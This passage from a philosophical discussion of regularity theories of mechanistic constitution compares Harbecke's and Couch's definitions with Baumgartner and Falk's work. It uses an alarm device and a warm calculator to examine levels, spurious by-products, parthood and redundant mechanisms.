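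In 2019 Harbecke gave a second example with the same structure, about people's tendency to conform to a group. In this example, oxytocin activity partly constitutes activity in the amygdala (a brain structure involved in emotion), which partly constitutes activity in a network for empathy, which partly or wholly constitutes the tendency to conform. He acknowledges that the data behind the oxytocin claim were statistical and that he simplified them by treating each activity as either on or off. The title of the study behind that claim also states that oxytocin attenuates amygdala responses to emotional faces. That is hard to reconcile with a formula on which oxytocin helps to guarantee amygdala activity, so the rat case is the better illustration.

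### Levels

Neuroscientists often say that receptors are at a lower level than memories. Harbecke tries to derive such claims from constitution. He takes a level to be a scientifically significant set of types, and assumes that each type belongs to only one level. One level is lower than another, or identical to it, if and only if some type in the first constitutes some type in the second.

He has to add "or identical to it" because, on his definition, every type constitutes itself. He uses alternatives to define a strictly lower level. If potentiation can occur without active NMDA receptors, it doesn't guarantee their activity and so doesn't constitute it. The receptors' activity still constitutes potentiation, which puts potentiation on the higher level. Without alternatives, each would constitute the other and both would be on the same level.

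In the alarm, P is on a higher level than its parts because it has two minimal sufficient conditions. Without C, the device would respond exactly when A and B are on, and P would be on the same level as A ∧ B. Levels do not depend on size, so types whose instances take up regions of very different sizes can be on the same level. A mechanism can also have many more levels than the familiar series of molecules, cells and organs. It is odd, though, that removing an alternative way of producing a phenomenon should move it to a lower level.

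Harbecke adds a rule that makes "lower than or identical to" transitive, so that receptor activation is never on a higher level than spatial memory. He needs a separate rule because constitution is not always transitive. Let G* consist in A and B both being on, let K* consist in A being on and B off, and let H* occur exactly when G* or K* does. B is part of the only minimal sufficient condition of G*, and G* is a minimal sufficient condition of H*. But H* occurs whenever A is on, whether B is on or off. B is therefore redundant for H*, even though it helps to constitute G*, which helps to constitute H*.

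Many types are not related by constitution. To compare the levels of some of these, Harbecke borrows the view of Craver and William Bechtel that causes and effects are always on the same level, which he admits is a strong assumption. Even with it, his rules give no way to compare types that are connected neither by constitution nor by causation, such as the reaction of a pigment in a human eye and the release of ions in a Mimosa leaf.

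Harbecke accepts this limit. He quotes Arnon Levy's observation that the theory provides levels only "within a particular system or mechanism", and replies that this may hinder the unification of cognitive science but does not make the theory's conclusions false. The reply seems adequate for a theory of constitution. Bechtel and Craver have also denied, at times, that there is any general way to compare the levels of unrelated types. But the resulting notion of a level is weaker than the ordinary notion of "the molecular level", which covers molecules in every organism.

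The definition derives levels from constitution, but a program for finding constitution needs the levels first. Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt describe such a program in *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*. It turns tables of on/off data into models with several levels, and the user has to specify each factor's level because the program could not otherwise distinguish constitution from causation. This is not viciously circular, because the definition also contains the parthood clause, and a researcher may know where things happen before knowing what constitutes what. The user has to supply that information about location because the tables don't contain it.

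### How the definition differs from Couch's

Harbecke describes the regularity account as mainly Couch's work and his own, but their definitions differ. Couch allows a component to be necessary on a particular occasion, given what actually happened. Harbecke defines constitution for types, so we have to work out what his definition implies for a particular occasion. In state 6 of the alarm, A and C are on, B is off, and the alarm responds. A is a constituent by type, but it contributes nothing on this occasion because its partner B is off. The natural way to extend Harbecke's definition to occasions is to require that the rest of A's minimal sufficient condition is also present, which correctly excludes A in state 6.

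Alternatives have a larger role in Harbecke's theory. Couch says only that a mechanism need not be necessary for its capacity, so his definition can be applied to a single mechanism without asking which others could underlie the same capacity. Harbecke includes all the alternatives in the definition and requires them to be jointly necessary. That lets him derive levels from constitution, but it also means that a full statement of what constitutes a phenomenon has to include undiscovered mechanisms. He uses the placeholders to make this requirement manageable.

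The parthood clause plays the same role in Harbecke's account as realization does in Couch's. It is explicit, and one can check it by finding out where and when things happen. Realization, as Couch understands it, also guarantees that the capacity must be present if the mechanism is, whereas Harbecke's definition requires only a non-redundant pattern among types whose instances occupy the same regions.

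## Spurious regularities and idle parts

The classic objection to regularity theories of causation is an example that Mackie adapted from Bertrand Russell. Day after day, factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock and workers in London stop work a moment later, but the Manchester hooters don't cause the London workers to stop.

Appealing to INUS conditions does not solve this problem. The sounding of the Manchester hooters is not sufficient by itself for Londoners to stop work, since something other than the time, such as a fire drill, can set the hooters off. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) shows how extra conditions restore the sufficiency. Suppose that the Manchester hooters sound exactly when it is five o'clock and they are in working order, or when something else sets them off. Suppose also that Londoners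 stop work exactly when it is five o'clock and the usual arrangements are in place in London, or when something else stops them. If the Manchester hooters sound and nothing else has set them off, it must be five o'clock, and if the London arrangements are also in place, Londoners stop work. These conditions are jointly sufficient, but would not be without the hooters, so the Manchester hooters are an INUS condition of Londoners' stopping work.

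Mackie concluded that his theory was at best incomplete and appealed to causal priority to complete it. As a first approximation, one event is causally prior to a second if an agent could have prevented the second by preventing the first. The sounding of the Manchester hooters fails this test, because silencing them would not keep anyone in London at work. In his final version Mackie dropped the agent and required that the cause was already fixed at a time when the effect was still open, but he did not think this analysis succeeded.

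### A warm calculator

The same trouble threatens theories of constitution whenever a working part has a by-product inside the system. Imagine a pocket calculator with a main chip and a backup chip, either of which can do additions by itself. The main chip warms the inside of the calculator. Charging the battery warms it too, but the backup chip uses too little power to do so. Let

- K = the main chip runs,
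- Y = the backup chip runs,
- X = the battery charges,
- H = the inside of the calculator is warm,
- P = the calculator adds (the phenomenon).

(X and Y stand for particular factors here. They are not placeholders, as they were in Harbecke's formulas.) Two formulas describe the device:

H ↔ K ∨ X

P ↔ K ∨ Y

The main chip causes the warmth and helps to constitute the adding, while the warmth contributes nothing to the adding. K, X and Y vary independently, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states:

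| State | K | X | Y | H | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the calculator is warm and the battery is not charging, the main chip must be running, so the calculator must be adding. In the table, H ∧ ¬X holds in states 3 and 4, and P occurs in both. Neither conjunct is sufficient alone, because H holds without P in state 6 and ¬X holds without P in state 8. H ∧ ¬X is therefore a minimal sufficient condition of P, and the warmth is an INUS condition of the adding.

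The idle part D of the alarm device was already excluded, because removing it from a sufficient condition always leaves the condition sufficient. Couch's definition requires something more to exclude H. He can say that warmth together with an uncharging battery does not *realize* the capacity to add, which seems right, but then the undefined notion of realization, rather than the INUS rule, excludes the by-product.

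Harbecke's definition also requires the disjunction of minimal sufficient conditions to be minimally necessary. Graßhoff and May proposed this requirement for causation in 2001, and Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, works through a case with the same logical form as the calculator. P has three minimal sufficient conditions that ever hold, which give

(H ∧ ¬X) ∨ K ∨ Y

One can delete H ∧ ¬X, because K ∨ Y still holds in every state in which P occurs. One can't delete K instead, because the remaining (H ∧ ¬X) ∨ Y does not hold in state 2, in which the main chip runs, the battery charges and the backup chip is off. One can't delete Y either, because of states 5 and 7. So K ∨ Y is the only minimal theory of P, and H does not appear in it.

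(The combination "X and not H" never occurs, so it is trivially true that P occurs whenever it does. Baumgartner's example of such an empty regularity is that the presence and absence of oxygen together are sufficient for a match to light. He first excludes empty conditions by a separate rule, but then notes that minimal necessity makes the rule unnecessary, since a disjunct that never holds is always superfluous.)

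In *Boolean Difference-Making*, Baumgartner and Falk connect these deletions with the idea that a cause makes a difference. They prove that a formula contains nothing superfluous exactly when every factor in it has a "difference-making pair". This is a pair of states, one with both the factor and the outcome present and the other with both absent. The rest of the factor's own condition must hold in both states, and no alternative condition may hold in either. States 2 and 6 are such a pair for K. H has no such pair in the three-part formula, because the pair would have to include a state in which the calculator is warm with the main chip off and the battery not charging, and no such state exists.

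States 2 and 6 are also the two on which the defence depends. If state 6 never occurred, warmth alone would be sufficient for adding, and H ∨ Y would be a second minimal theory. If state 2 never occurred, (H ∧ ¬X) ∨ Y would be a second minimal theory.

The defence also depends on someone having found K. Researchers who have recorded only H, X, Y and P will find that H ∧ ¬X and Y are each minimally sufficient for adding, and that the calculator sometimes adds when neither holds. They will suppose that some unknown alternative accounts for the remaining cases and keep H in their formula. Baumgartner describes this stage of research in his causal example, where the spurious condition drops out only when the scientists add the common cause.

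He also reports a warning sign that May identified in 1999. The two halves of a spurious condition like H ∧ ¬X can never both be false, since a calculator that isn't warm isn't charging either. Researchers can notice this before they know about K. It is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because two genuine constituents could be coupled so that at least one is always active.

### When nothing else warms the calculator

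Now suppose that the calculator runs on a disposable battery, so that X never occurs. Only states 3, 4, 7 and 8 remain, and in these the calculator is warm exactly when the main chip runs. There are now two minimal theories of P:

P ↔ K ∨ Y

P ↔ H ∨ Y

They fit equally well because they are true in exactly the same states. For the causal version, Baumgartner holds that perfectly correlated factors can't be interpreted causally at all, so his theory doesn't determine which of them causes the other. Harbecke's definition, however, wrongly counts the warmth as constitutively relevant to the adding. The warmth belongs to a minimal theory, and it meets the parthood clause because it is inside the calculator while the calculator adds.

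Withholding judgment about perfect correlations would not be a good policy for constitution anyway, because we should expect a chip to be perfectly correlated with the activity of its transistors. Let T be the joint activity of the transistors that make up the main chip, and suppose that the chip runs exactly when T occurs. Then T ∨ Y is also a minimal theory of P. T and H are both perfectly correlated with K, but T is part of how the calculator adds and H is not. A theory of constitution has to be able to accept T and reject H.

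### Adding factors

Regularity theorists usually respond to spurious formulas by adding factors to the analysis. This may reveal a better explanation of the same cases, as when the researchers discover K. It may also bring in new cases, because a factor that the field had held constant can now vary.

Baumgartner and Falk give an example in which the new cases matter. In a table of eight configurations, D occurs exactly when only one of A and B is present, or when A is present and C is absent. The last clause could equally be "or when B is present and C is absent", since it matters only when A and B are both present. Read causally, the two formulas disagree about whether A or B works together with the absence of C. A fifth factor, E, was present in all eight configurations. Adding E to the table brings in eight more in which it is absent, and only a formula with B in the last clause remains.

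The same thing happens with the calculator if some calculators of this kind have rechargeable batteries. Adding X to the analysis then brings back states 1, 2, 5 and 6, and H drops out. But if none of them ever charges and nothing else ever warms them, including X adds a column of zeros to the table but no new states, so H ∨ Y remains a minimal theory.

On Baumgartner and Falk's definition, a factor is causally relevant to an outcome only if it belongs to a minimal theory of the outcome for some set of factors and still belongs to one after every suitable addition to that set. An addition is suitable only if the factors are "modally independent", which rules out factors that stand in relations such as supervenience, constitution or grounding.

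This restriction prevents a direct transfer to constitution, because K and P are not modally independent. If one lifted the restriction for the phenomenon but kept it for the candidate constituents, one could not add the transistors to an analysis that already contains the chip, although a full account of how the calculator adds must include both. One would have to assign the factors to levels first and then analyse each level separately.

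The stability requirement does carry over, and it handles the spurious formula of the researchers who haven't found K, but it can't handle the disposable battery. To deal with the battery, Baumgartner and Falk assume that every complete distribution of facts corresponds to exactly one causal structure, which they call causal uniqueness. They grant that one can devise toy worlds where this assumption fails, and say that their theory does not apply to such worlds. They consider the actual world complex enough for the assumption to hold.

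They are probably right about warmth, since calculators also get warm when left in the sun. They are less clearly right about by-products that have only one natural source. Suppose a species of bacterium produces a certain waste molecule only when it digests a certain sugar, and the molecule occurs nowhere else. If a biologist adds the molecule to bacteria that have no sugar, and they don't start digesting, the molecule is present without the phenomenon. If nobody ever does this, the molecule may remain in a minimal theory forever. But whether it contributed to digestion a million years ago surely doesn't depend on whether someone will one day run that experiment.

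### Deleting whole formulas

Baumgartner and Falk also found a kind of redundancy that earlier regularity theorists had overlooked. For example, a city has power exactly when either its nuclear plant is operational or its wind farm is operational and there is wind. An alarm goes off exactly when at least one of the two plants is not operational. Together, these statements entail that the nuclear plant is operational exactly when either the city has power and the wind farm is not operational, or the alarm is off.

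No part of this derived formula is superfluous, so it passes both rounds of deletion. Yet it would make the city's power supply a cause of the plant's being operational. Baumgartner and Falk reject it because the whole formula is superfluous given the other two. They call this a structural redundancy. When they drew causal structures at random and simulated the resulting tables, about 35 percent of the draws produced formulas that run backwards from effects to causes.

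The alarm device from the earlier sections has the same form if one adds a pilot light L that is on exactly when part A or part C is off. The formula for part C is then

C ↔ (¬A ∧ P) ∨ ¬L

which seems to make the response of the whole device a constituent of the activity of one of its parts. Deleting structurally redundant formulas gets rid of this just as it does in the causal case. But Harbecke's parthood clause gets rid of it anyway, because the response of the whole device does not fit inside part C. Mierau and colleagues still need the deletion in their program, since they also want to model the causal relations among the parts at each level.

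Structural redundancy does not help with the warm calculator. When X never occurs, K ↔ H is true, which makes K ∨ Y ↔ P and H ∨ Y ↔ P equivalent, so either can be deleted but not both. Baumgartner and Falk count a formula as structurally redundant only if it belongs to no minimal selection of formulas that expresses all the regularities in the table. Each of these two belongs to some minimal selection, so neither is structurally redundant.

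*A New Minimality Condition for Boolean Accounts of Causal Regularities* argues that the reasons for strengthening Mackie's original condition also support a stronger one than recent theories use. But when X never occurs, any deletion rule that uses only the table must keep both K and H or reject both, because their columns are identical and swapping the two letters leaves the table unchanged.

### Accidental regularities

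The warmth is physically connected with the adding, because the main chip is responsible for both. Some regularities have no such connection. Suppose an engineer builds a prototype with 5,000 idle parts, each on or off at random in each run. She runs it ten times and scraps it, and nobody ever builds another. The chance that a given idle part is on in exactly the runs where the phenomenon occurs is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so one should expect about five to match it perfectly.

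Let Z be one of them. Z ↔ P is true of every run there will ever be, so Z by itself is a minimal theory of P. Adding factors can't change this, because it only makes the description of the same ten runs more detailed.

Baumgartner has two ways of excluding Z in the causal case, and neither works well for constitution. He requires causes and effects to be close together in space and time, which blocks pairs such as the first human step on the moon and the first non-stop balloon flight around the world. But the parts of a device are always close to what the device does, so this requirement doesn't exclude Z. He also requires every effect to have at least two alternative causes, because he uses the alternatives to tell causes from effects. Harbecke allows for phenomena that have only one mechanism, and he would have to give that up to exclude Z this way.

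The traditional way to exclude spurious regularities is to require laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Stuart Mill with the point that mere regular association isn't enough for causation. A cock crows before every sunrise, but that regularity is not a law of nature. Frank Ramsey and David Lewis later developed Mill's account, and on their version a generalization is a law if it follows from every true system of axioms that best balances simplicity against information. Andreas and Günther take the same view of accidental regularities, and on the version of Lewis's regularity theory that they describe, the effect has to follow from premises that include the laws.

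For constitution, this means that a set of parts counts as sufficient only if the phenomenon follows from their activity together with the laws and the make-up of the system. The match between Z and P does not follow from any such premises, so Z is excluded. The warmth is excluded too, even if X never occurs, because no law prevents other things from warming a calculator. The main chip stays, because the laws and its wiring guarantee that the calculator adds when the chip runs.

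This works only if the field doesn't include the absence of other heat sources. If the field specifies that only the main chip ever warms this calculator, then adding follows from warmth after all. Mackie left the choice of what to include largely arbitrary, but here it determines whether the warmth is a constituent, so a defender of laws needs a principled way to make it. Laws also wouldn't help if they made it impossible for a by-product and its source to occur without each other.

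Counterfactuals lead to the same verdicts more directly. If the disposable-battery calculator had been warm with both chips off, it would not have added. If the engineer had switched Z on in a run where the phenomenon did not occur, the phenomenon still would not have occurred. But the table of actual cases does not determine what would have happened in other cases, so a regularity theorist who uses counterfactuals needs some basis for them. Laws are the obvious candidate.

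Baumgartner and Falk would resist either remedy if it involved more than patterns in what actually happens, because they hold that a combination of factors is empirically possible only if it exists somewhere in the actual world. Ramsey–Lewis laws are compatible with this view, since they too are only patterns in the facts. Their drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the balance between simplicity and information depends partly on how people want to organize their knowledge.

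Harbecke could accept that drawback more easily than he could count Z as a constituent. His definition would be less economical, since it would no longer take only parthood for granted. Couch doesn't need the repair, because a coincidence can't provide the metaphysical guarantee he requires.

### What a manipulability test finds

An experimenter would quickly rule out the warmth as constitutively relevant. For the bottom-up test, she cools the calculator with a fan while the main chip runs, and it keeps adding. She then warms it with a hairdryer while both chips are off, and it does not start adding. For the top-down test, she has the calculator do a sum with the main chip, and it becomes warm. This manipulation is fat-handed, since it acts on the chip directly. The warmth is a sterile effect in Craver's sense, because it changes with the phenomenon but changing it does not affect the phenomenon.

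Craver uses the same grounds to exclude the changes in blood flow that accompany mental tasks. In a passage that Baumgartner and Casini quote, he says that preventing the increase in blood flow would not prevent anyone from performing the task. But his account excludes the warmth, like any sterile effect, only on the stronger reading, which requires a part to pass both tests to count as relevant.

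The hairdryer does the same job as the missing heat source X. Using it with both chips off produces state 6, and using it while only the main chip runs produces state 2. Once both states have occurred, H drops out of the minimal theory as well, and the regularity theorist reaches the same conclusion as the experimenter. If nobody ever warms or cools the calculator, the two approaches differ, because a defender of manipulability can still appeal to what would have happened if someone had used the hairdryer, but a regularity theorist who counts only actual cases cannot.

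## Telling constitution from causation by parthood

A pocket calculator adds when its main chip runs. It also adds when someone enters a sum and presses the equals key, provided the chip works. The chip's running and the key press each belong to a minimal sufficient condition of the adding, but the chip's running helps to constitute the adding, while the key press causes it. A table of which factors occur together does not show this difference. Couch and Harbecke both borrowed the logical form of their definitions from theories of causation, so both need something else to exclude causes. Harbecke appeals to where and when things happen, and Couch to how strongly a mechanism guarantees its capacity.

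Harbecke's approach relies on the common view that a cause and its effect must be wholly distinct, which Krickel calls a platitude in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*. A constituent is not wholly distinct from its phenomenon. For instance, a mouse's hippocampus is part of the mouse and is active while the mouse navigates a water maze. If overlap rules out causation, the activity of the hippocampus does not cause the navigation.

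Baumgartner and Casini consider this kind of argument inconclusive. Few theories of causation explicitly forbid a cause to overlap with its effect. Mackie's definition of an INUS condition does not, and Leuridan allows such overlap. Harbecke acknowledges that his theory of constitution still lacks an accompanying theory of causation, so he would have to choose one that forbids overlap. Baumgartner and Casini also suspect that his relation is not distinctly non-causal, because he analyses it so much like causation, though they do not argue the point in detail. The first two clauses of his definition would apply equally well to causes, so only the parthood clause can distinguish constitution from causation.

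### Why the regions must coincide

The clause applies whenever a constituent φ occurs together with X₁, the rest of its minimal sufficient condition. Half (a) requires the region of space and time that φ and X₁ jointly occupy to lie within the phenomenon's region, and half (b) requires the reverse, so the two regions must be the same. A single constituent can still be smaller than the phenomenon, but the whole condition must fill exactly the same space as the phenomenon, for exactly as long.

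Harbecke (2014), in *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels*, gives another reason for half (b). He wants a criterion for reducing one type to another. If a phenomenon has only one minimal sufficient condition, the phenomenon and the condition always occur together, and half (b) ensures that they also occupy the same regions. He concludes that they are a single type. He follows D. H. Mellor in holding that two types are identical if the laws of nature make them coincide, whereas David Lewis required them to coincide in every possible world.

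Harbecke's informal descriptions of the clause are looser. In the 2014 paper he explains half (b) as requiring the mechanism to occupy no less space or time than the phenomenon. In 2019 he wrote that the phenomenon occurs "(at least partially)" in the same place and time as its mechanisms, and that it occupies no less space and time than its complete mechanism. This description includes overlap and half (a) but omits half (b). But the formal clause is the same in both papers and requires the regions to coincide.

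This requirement causes trouble when the parts of a mechanism act in turn. Suppose the response lasts two seconds. Parts A and B of the alarm device are active during the first and close a relay, which is active during the second. As before, A and B form one slice, with its own minimal sufficient condition, and the relay forms another. Each condition covers only one of the two seconds, so neither contains the whole response, and A, B and the relay all fail half (b).

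Harbecke could expand each condition with factors that last throughout and fill the rest of the device. But if those factors are non-redundant, they become constituents too. He could instead combine the regions of all the constituents that are active on an occasion and compare the result with the phenomenon. His phrase "complete mechanism" suggests that he may have this in mind. But this clause would differ from the one he published because, as he points out, all the constituents together do not form a minimal condition.

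Alternatives that operate at the same time cause a similar problem. In state 2 of the alarm, A, B and C are all on. The clause requires one response exactly where A and B are and another exactly where C is. C is in a different place, so the device would have to respond twice at once. Half (a) alone avoids this, because a single response extending through the whole device contains all three parts.

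### Triggers and earlier causes

The clause correctly excludes most triggers. Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, accept that one can describe the nerve signal that makes a muscle contract as a cause of the contraction, while the mechanism in the muscle constitutes it. The signal travels along the nerve before the muscle contracts, so any condition that includes it extends beyond the contraction and fails half (a). Requiring only overlap would be too weak, since a condition that combines the signal with processes in the muscle partially overlaps with the contraction.

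But half (a) applies to whole conditions, so a trigger can cause a genuine constituent to be excluded. Suppose that B in the alarm is a button across the street, which someone has to press while A is active. A and B still form a minimal sufficient condition, but that condition now extends outside the device, so it fails half (a) and A is excluded along with the button. Harbecke can avoid this by treating the button press as part of the field. If one considers only the occasions on which someone presses the button, A is sufficient by itself and lies inside the device. The clause handles triggers correctly as long as one chooses the field this way.

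A cause can also be inside the system but end before the phenomenon begins. Kaiser and Krickel use Craver's example of a nerve cell releasing a neurotransmitter (a chemical that carries the signal to the next cell). Before the release, calcium channels open, calcium flows in and a pore forms. The channels are parts of the cell, so they satisfy Craver's parthood clause, which requires only that X be a part of S. Krickel thinks that the component must also be active while the phenomenon occurs, and Harbecke includes this requirement by using regions of both space and time. If the channels have finished opening before the release begins, their opening is then correctly classified as a cause of the release and not a constituent.

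The clause gives a definite answer only after someone has specified where the phenomenon begins and ends. If a neuroscientist wants to explain the whole process from the arrival of a signal to the release, the opening of the channels lies within it and can be a constituent. Kaiser and Krickel make a similar point about protein synthesis. One can explain why there is now a protein by describing the causes that led to it, or explain the process of making it by describing what the cell's components do at each step. They conclude that these are explanations of different phenomena, so the same event can be a cause of one and a constituent of the other.

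### Blood supply

A constant supply of blood flows through a rat's hippocampus while the rat learns a maze, and the rat would stop learning if the flow stopped. (This supply is distinct from the small increase in flow during a mental task, which Craver treats as a by-product.) The supply is a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition and lies inside the rat while the rat learns, so it satisfies half (a). Half (b) does not exclude it, because adding something to a mechanism can only make the mechanism's region larger.

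Minimality need not exclude the blood. Once the NMDA receptors and the other relevant parts are active, the blood adds nothing to the guarantee, but neither do A and B in the alarm once the relay has closed. Harbecke introduced slices to keep parts like A and B, and if they can count through an earlier slice, so can the blood.

Philosophers disagree about whether this result is wrong. Baumgartner and Casini note that in 2007 Craver did not count the beating heart as a constituent of completing a word from its first letters, even though nobody can complete a word without a heartbeat. Craver and colleagues later counted a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, as a constituent of the bicycle's movement. The bracket is what Baumgartner and Casini call a standing condition. It affects how the bicycle moves, but pedalling does not change it.

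Baumgartner and Casini object that if standing conditions can be constituents, then gravity, moderate temperatures and oxygen become constituents of almost everything. One could require a standing condition to be a proper part of the object that acts, which would admit the bracket and exclude gravity. Harbecke cannot easily use this solution, because his theory contains only regions and their types, and gravity is present in the bicycle's region just as the bracket is. His restriction to specific entities engaged in specific activities may exclude gravity and temperature, but not flowing blood.

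The clause is therefore too weak to separate constituents from background conditions. It also makes the heart's status depend, oddly, on where the rat's memory develops. If the memory develops only in the hippocampus, the heart is outside the phenomenon, but if the rat as a whole develops it, the heart is inside.

Things that share the phenomenon's region but make no difference to it are easier to exclude. Harbecke considers a causal chain that runs through the same place at the same time as the phenomenon but has no effect on the behaviour by which researchers detect the phenomenon. His method excludes such a chain without the parthood clause, because varying the chain makes no difference.

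### Small parts of large animals

Harbecke's chain of explanation leads from NMDA receptors at synapses to a rat that develops a spatial memory. The receptors are inside the rat, so half (a) is satisfied. Half (b) is harder to satisfy. At each step of the chain, further factors may enlarge the region, from the synapses to the hippocampus and then to the rat. If the whole rat develops the memory, the factors at the last step have to fill the whole rat, including its fur, and each has to be non-redundant. But the fur is presumably redundant, since a shaved rat could still learn a maze.

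Harbecke could reply that only the brain develops the memory. In his criticism of Craver, he writes that receptor activity and the acquisition of spatial memory take place in "the very same" region. This is doubtful, because the receptors occupy only a tiny part of the hippocampus. The reply also fails for a behaviour such as swimming to a platform, which involves the legs. Kaiser and Krickel hold that a phenomenon consists of an object and a behaviour or process in which the object is involved. If the object is the rat, the phenomenon is as large as the rat, and half (b) wrongly excludes the synapses unless the rest of the mechanism fills the rat.

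Half (a) alone gives the right result. Baumgartner and Casini require only this half in their own theory of constitution, and they understand parthood simply as the containment of one region in another.

Harbecke would lose less by dropping half (b) than one might expect. Suppose that a phenomenon has only one minimal sufficient condition, so that the condition and the phenomenon are each sufficient for the other. He could still treat the two as identical if each constitutes the other, because half (a), applied in both directions, makes their regions coincide. But he could no longer infer the identity from co-occurrence alone. Researchers would also have to check whether the phenomenon extends beyond its mechanism, which seems reasonable before declaring the two identical. He would lose his guarantee that no learning takes place where there is no mechanism, but a separate requirement could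 provide it without making every condition fill the whole phenomenon.

### Phenomena that unfold in stages

Suppose a rat spends ten minutes learning a maze, and a researcher blocks its NMDA receptors after six. The block changes only what happens afterwards. Described this way, an earlier event affects a later, distinct one, which looks like ordinary causation.

Harbecke discusses this as an objection to his theory. If changing a constituent only ever affects slightly later stages of the phenomenon, a method for finding causes seems to be enough. The parthood clause does not help, because the receptors' activity in the sixth minute is part of the ten minutes of learning but not part of the learning in the seventh minute.

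Harbecke's first reply is that causes have to match their effects in level of detail, a requirement called proportionality. Suppose that part C of the alarm is on whenever its voltage is above 3 volts. One night it reaches 3.2 volts, the alarm responds and a guard turns up. The guard would also have come if C had reached 3.4 volts, so the exact voltage is too specific to be the cause of his arrival, and C's being on is a better candidate. Harbecke argues that constituents are often too microscopic in this way to cause the phenomenon's stages. He gives the same answer to critics who say that constituents are merely causes of the phenomenon's output, such as the behaviour that researchers measure. However, he says only that proportionality may be a key criterion for causation.

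The argument from grain depends on how closely causes must match their effects. If a cause had to be necessary for its effect, a short circuit would not cause a fire that an overturned stove could also have started. No INUS condition with an alternative would be a cause, which a regularity theorist can hardly accept. One could limit the requirement to cases where the more specific type is one way of having the more general type, as being at 3.2 volts is one way for C to be on. But then one would have to know that receptor activity is part of how the rat learns before concluding that it is too specific to cause the learning. This version of the argument therefore defends the distinction between constitution and causation but cannot be used to draw it.

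An objector could also describe the stages in finer detail. The activity of the receptors matches the strengthening of the same synapses a moment later well enough, and there is no reason to deny that the activity causes the strengthening. Harbecke has a good answer to this version of the objection. The strengthening of a few synapses is another constituent of the rat's learning rather than a stage of it in the relevant sense, and constituents may cause each other without causing the phenomenon.

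Krickel accepts that components are causally related to temporal parts of the phenomenon and builds her own account on this. She takes manipulability to be a causal relation of this kind, but holds that constitutive relevance itself is not causal. What the receptors do in the sixth minute can cause what happens in the seventh without causing the whole ten minutes of learning, which had already begun. This seems to be the best response to the objection, and it is compatible with half (a). On this response, constituents can cause later stages of the phenomenon, though not the phenomenon as a whole, so a regularity theorist cannot distinguish constitution from causation by denying that constituents cause anything in the phenomenon. Craver and colleagues go further than Krickel by treating constituents as causal intermediates.

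Harbecke also replies that researchers often cannot determine the stages. His example is people's tendency to conform to a group. Psychologists usually detect it only through behaviour, so they can observe that the whole tendency has changed but not which stage changed inside someone's head. This may be a good reason not to use a method that requires data about stages, but it does not show that the stages do not exist, and constitution is supposed to be a relation in the world. The reply also fails for processes whose stages biologists can identify, such as protein synthesis. It also makes the parthood clause hard to apply, because if nobody can tell when a phenomenon is going on inside someone's head, nobody can check whether a receptor's activity falls within that time.

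### A guarantee stronger than causation

Couch does not need regions, because he claims that a mechanism guarantees its capacity more strongly than a cause guarantees its effect. He has to rely on this claim, since his other contrast with causation, that the capacity and the mechanism are simultaneous, would not be enough by itself. The warmth inside the calculator occurs at the same time as the adding, and a magnet holds up a paper clip for as long as the clip stays up, which looks like causation.

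It gives good results in the cases above. The nerve signal makes the muscle contract only because of the laws of nature, so it is a cause, and so is the opening of the calcium channels before the release. Small synapses can help to realize a capacity of a whole rat, because nothing in Couch's definition requires them to fill it. Even the blood supply drops out if one describes a mechanism by what its parts do. Once the receptors in an eye react differently to different colours and the optic nerve carries the difference away, the eye is telling colours apart, and the blood merely keeps the receptors going. (The same reasoning would exclude parts that act through a relay, however, if the phenomenon is only the final response.)

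But the guarantee may not be stronger than a causal one. If the mechanism includes the reactions of the pigments and the signals in the nerve, those activities may ensure that the eye discriminates colours whatever the laws are. Couch, however, defines a mechanism as a set of components and their organization. Under different laws, pigments with the same structure might not react to light, and an eye built the same way would then not tell colours apart. So the eye's structure would guarantee the capacity only given the laws, just as a short circuit and the conditions around it guarantee a fire only given the laws.

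Harbecke needs only a lawful guarantee, since he accepts lawful coincidence as sufficient even for identity. Couch cites a book on consciousness by Joseph Levine for the idea of a stronger necessity but does not explain how researchers could recognize it. Experiments show only what happens under the actual laws, so they cannot distinguish a metaphysical guarantee from a lawful one. Researchers can much more easily find out whether a receptor lies inside the eye and whether it is active while the eye distinguishes colours.

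## Redundant parts and multiple realization

Suppose that parts A, B and C of the alarm device are all active and the device is responding (states 1 and 2 of the table). If an engineer switches off only A or only B, the device still responds because C is on. If she switches off only C, it still responds because A and B are on. The minimal theory (A ∧ B) ∨ C nevertheless counts all three parts as constituents. If a part were relevant only when the system fails without it, this response would have no constituents.

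The formula gives two ways of getting a response, but it leaves open how they are related. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Simultaneous redundancy:** both mechanisms run together, as in state 1.
- **Backup:** C stays off while A and B do the job, and starts only if they fail.
- **Multiple realization:** some devices contain only A and B, and others contain only C. (Philosophers use this term when different mechanisms underlie the same phenomenon in different individuals.)

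The engineer can tell these apart by removing A from a device in which A and B are active:

| Arrangement | C before the removal | Result of removing A | Result of removing A and keeping C off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous redundancy | on | response continues | response stops |
| Backup | off | C starts, response continues | response stops |
| Multiple realization | absent | response stops | response stops |

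An engineer who disables A can observe a backup starting. With simultaneous redundancy, disabling A changes nothing else in the device, so the engineer has no sign that A was doing anything.

A backup that never fails also causes a problem for regularity theorists. If C starts whenever A and B are not both on, the device responds every time someone trips the alarm. Among those occasions, a condition with no factors in it is already sufficient for the response, so every factor is redundant and there are no constituents. Mackie's notion of a field rules this out, because the outcome must sometimes fail to occur within the field. If the field also includes occasions on which C is broken, A and B return to the minimal theory. But C's being in working order then guarantees a response too, since C will start if needed. Harbecke can exclude this extra factor because he restricts constituents to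 entities engaged in an activity, and being in working order is not an activity.

### Removing more than one part

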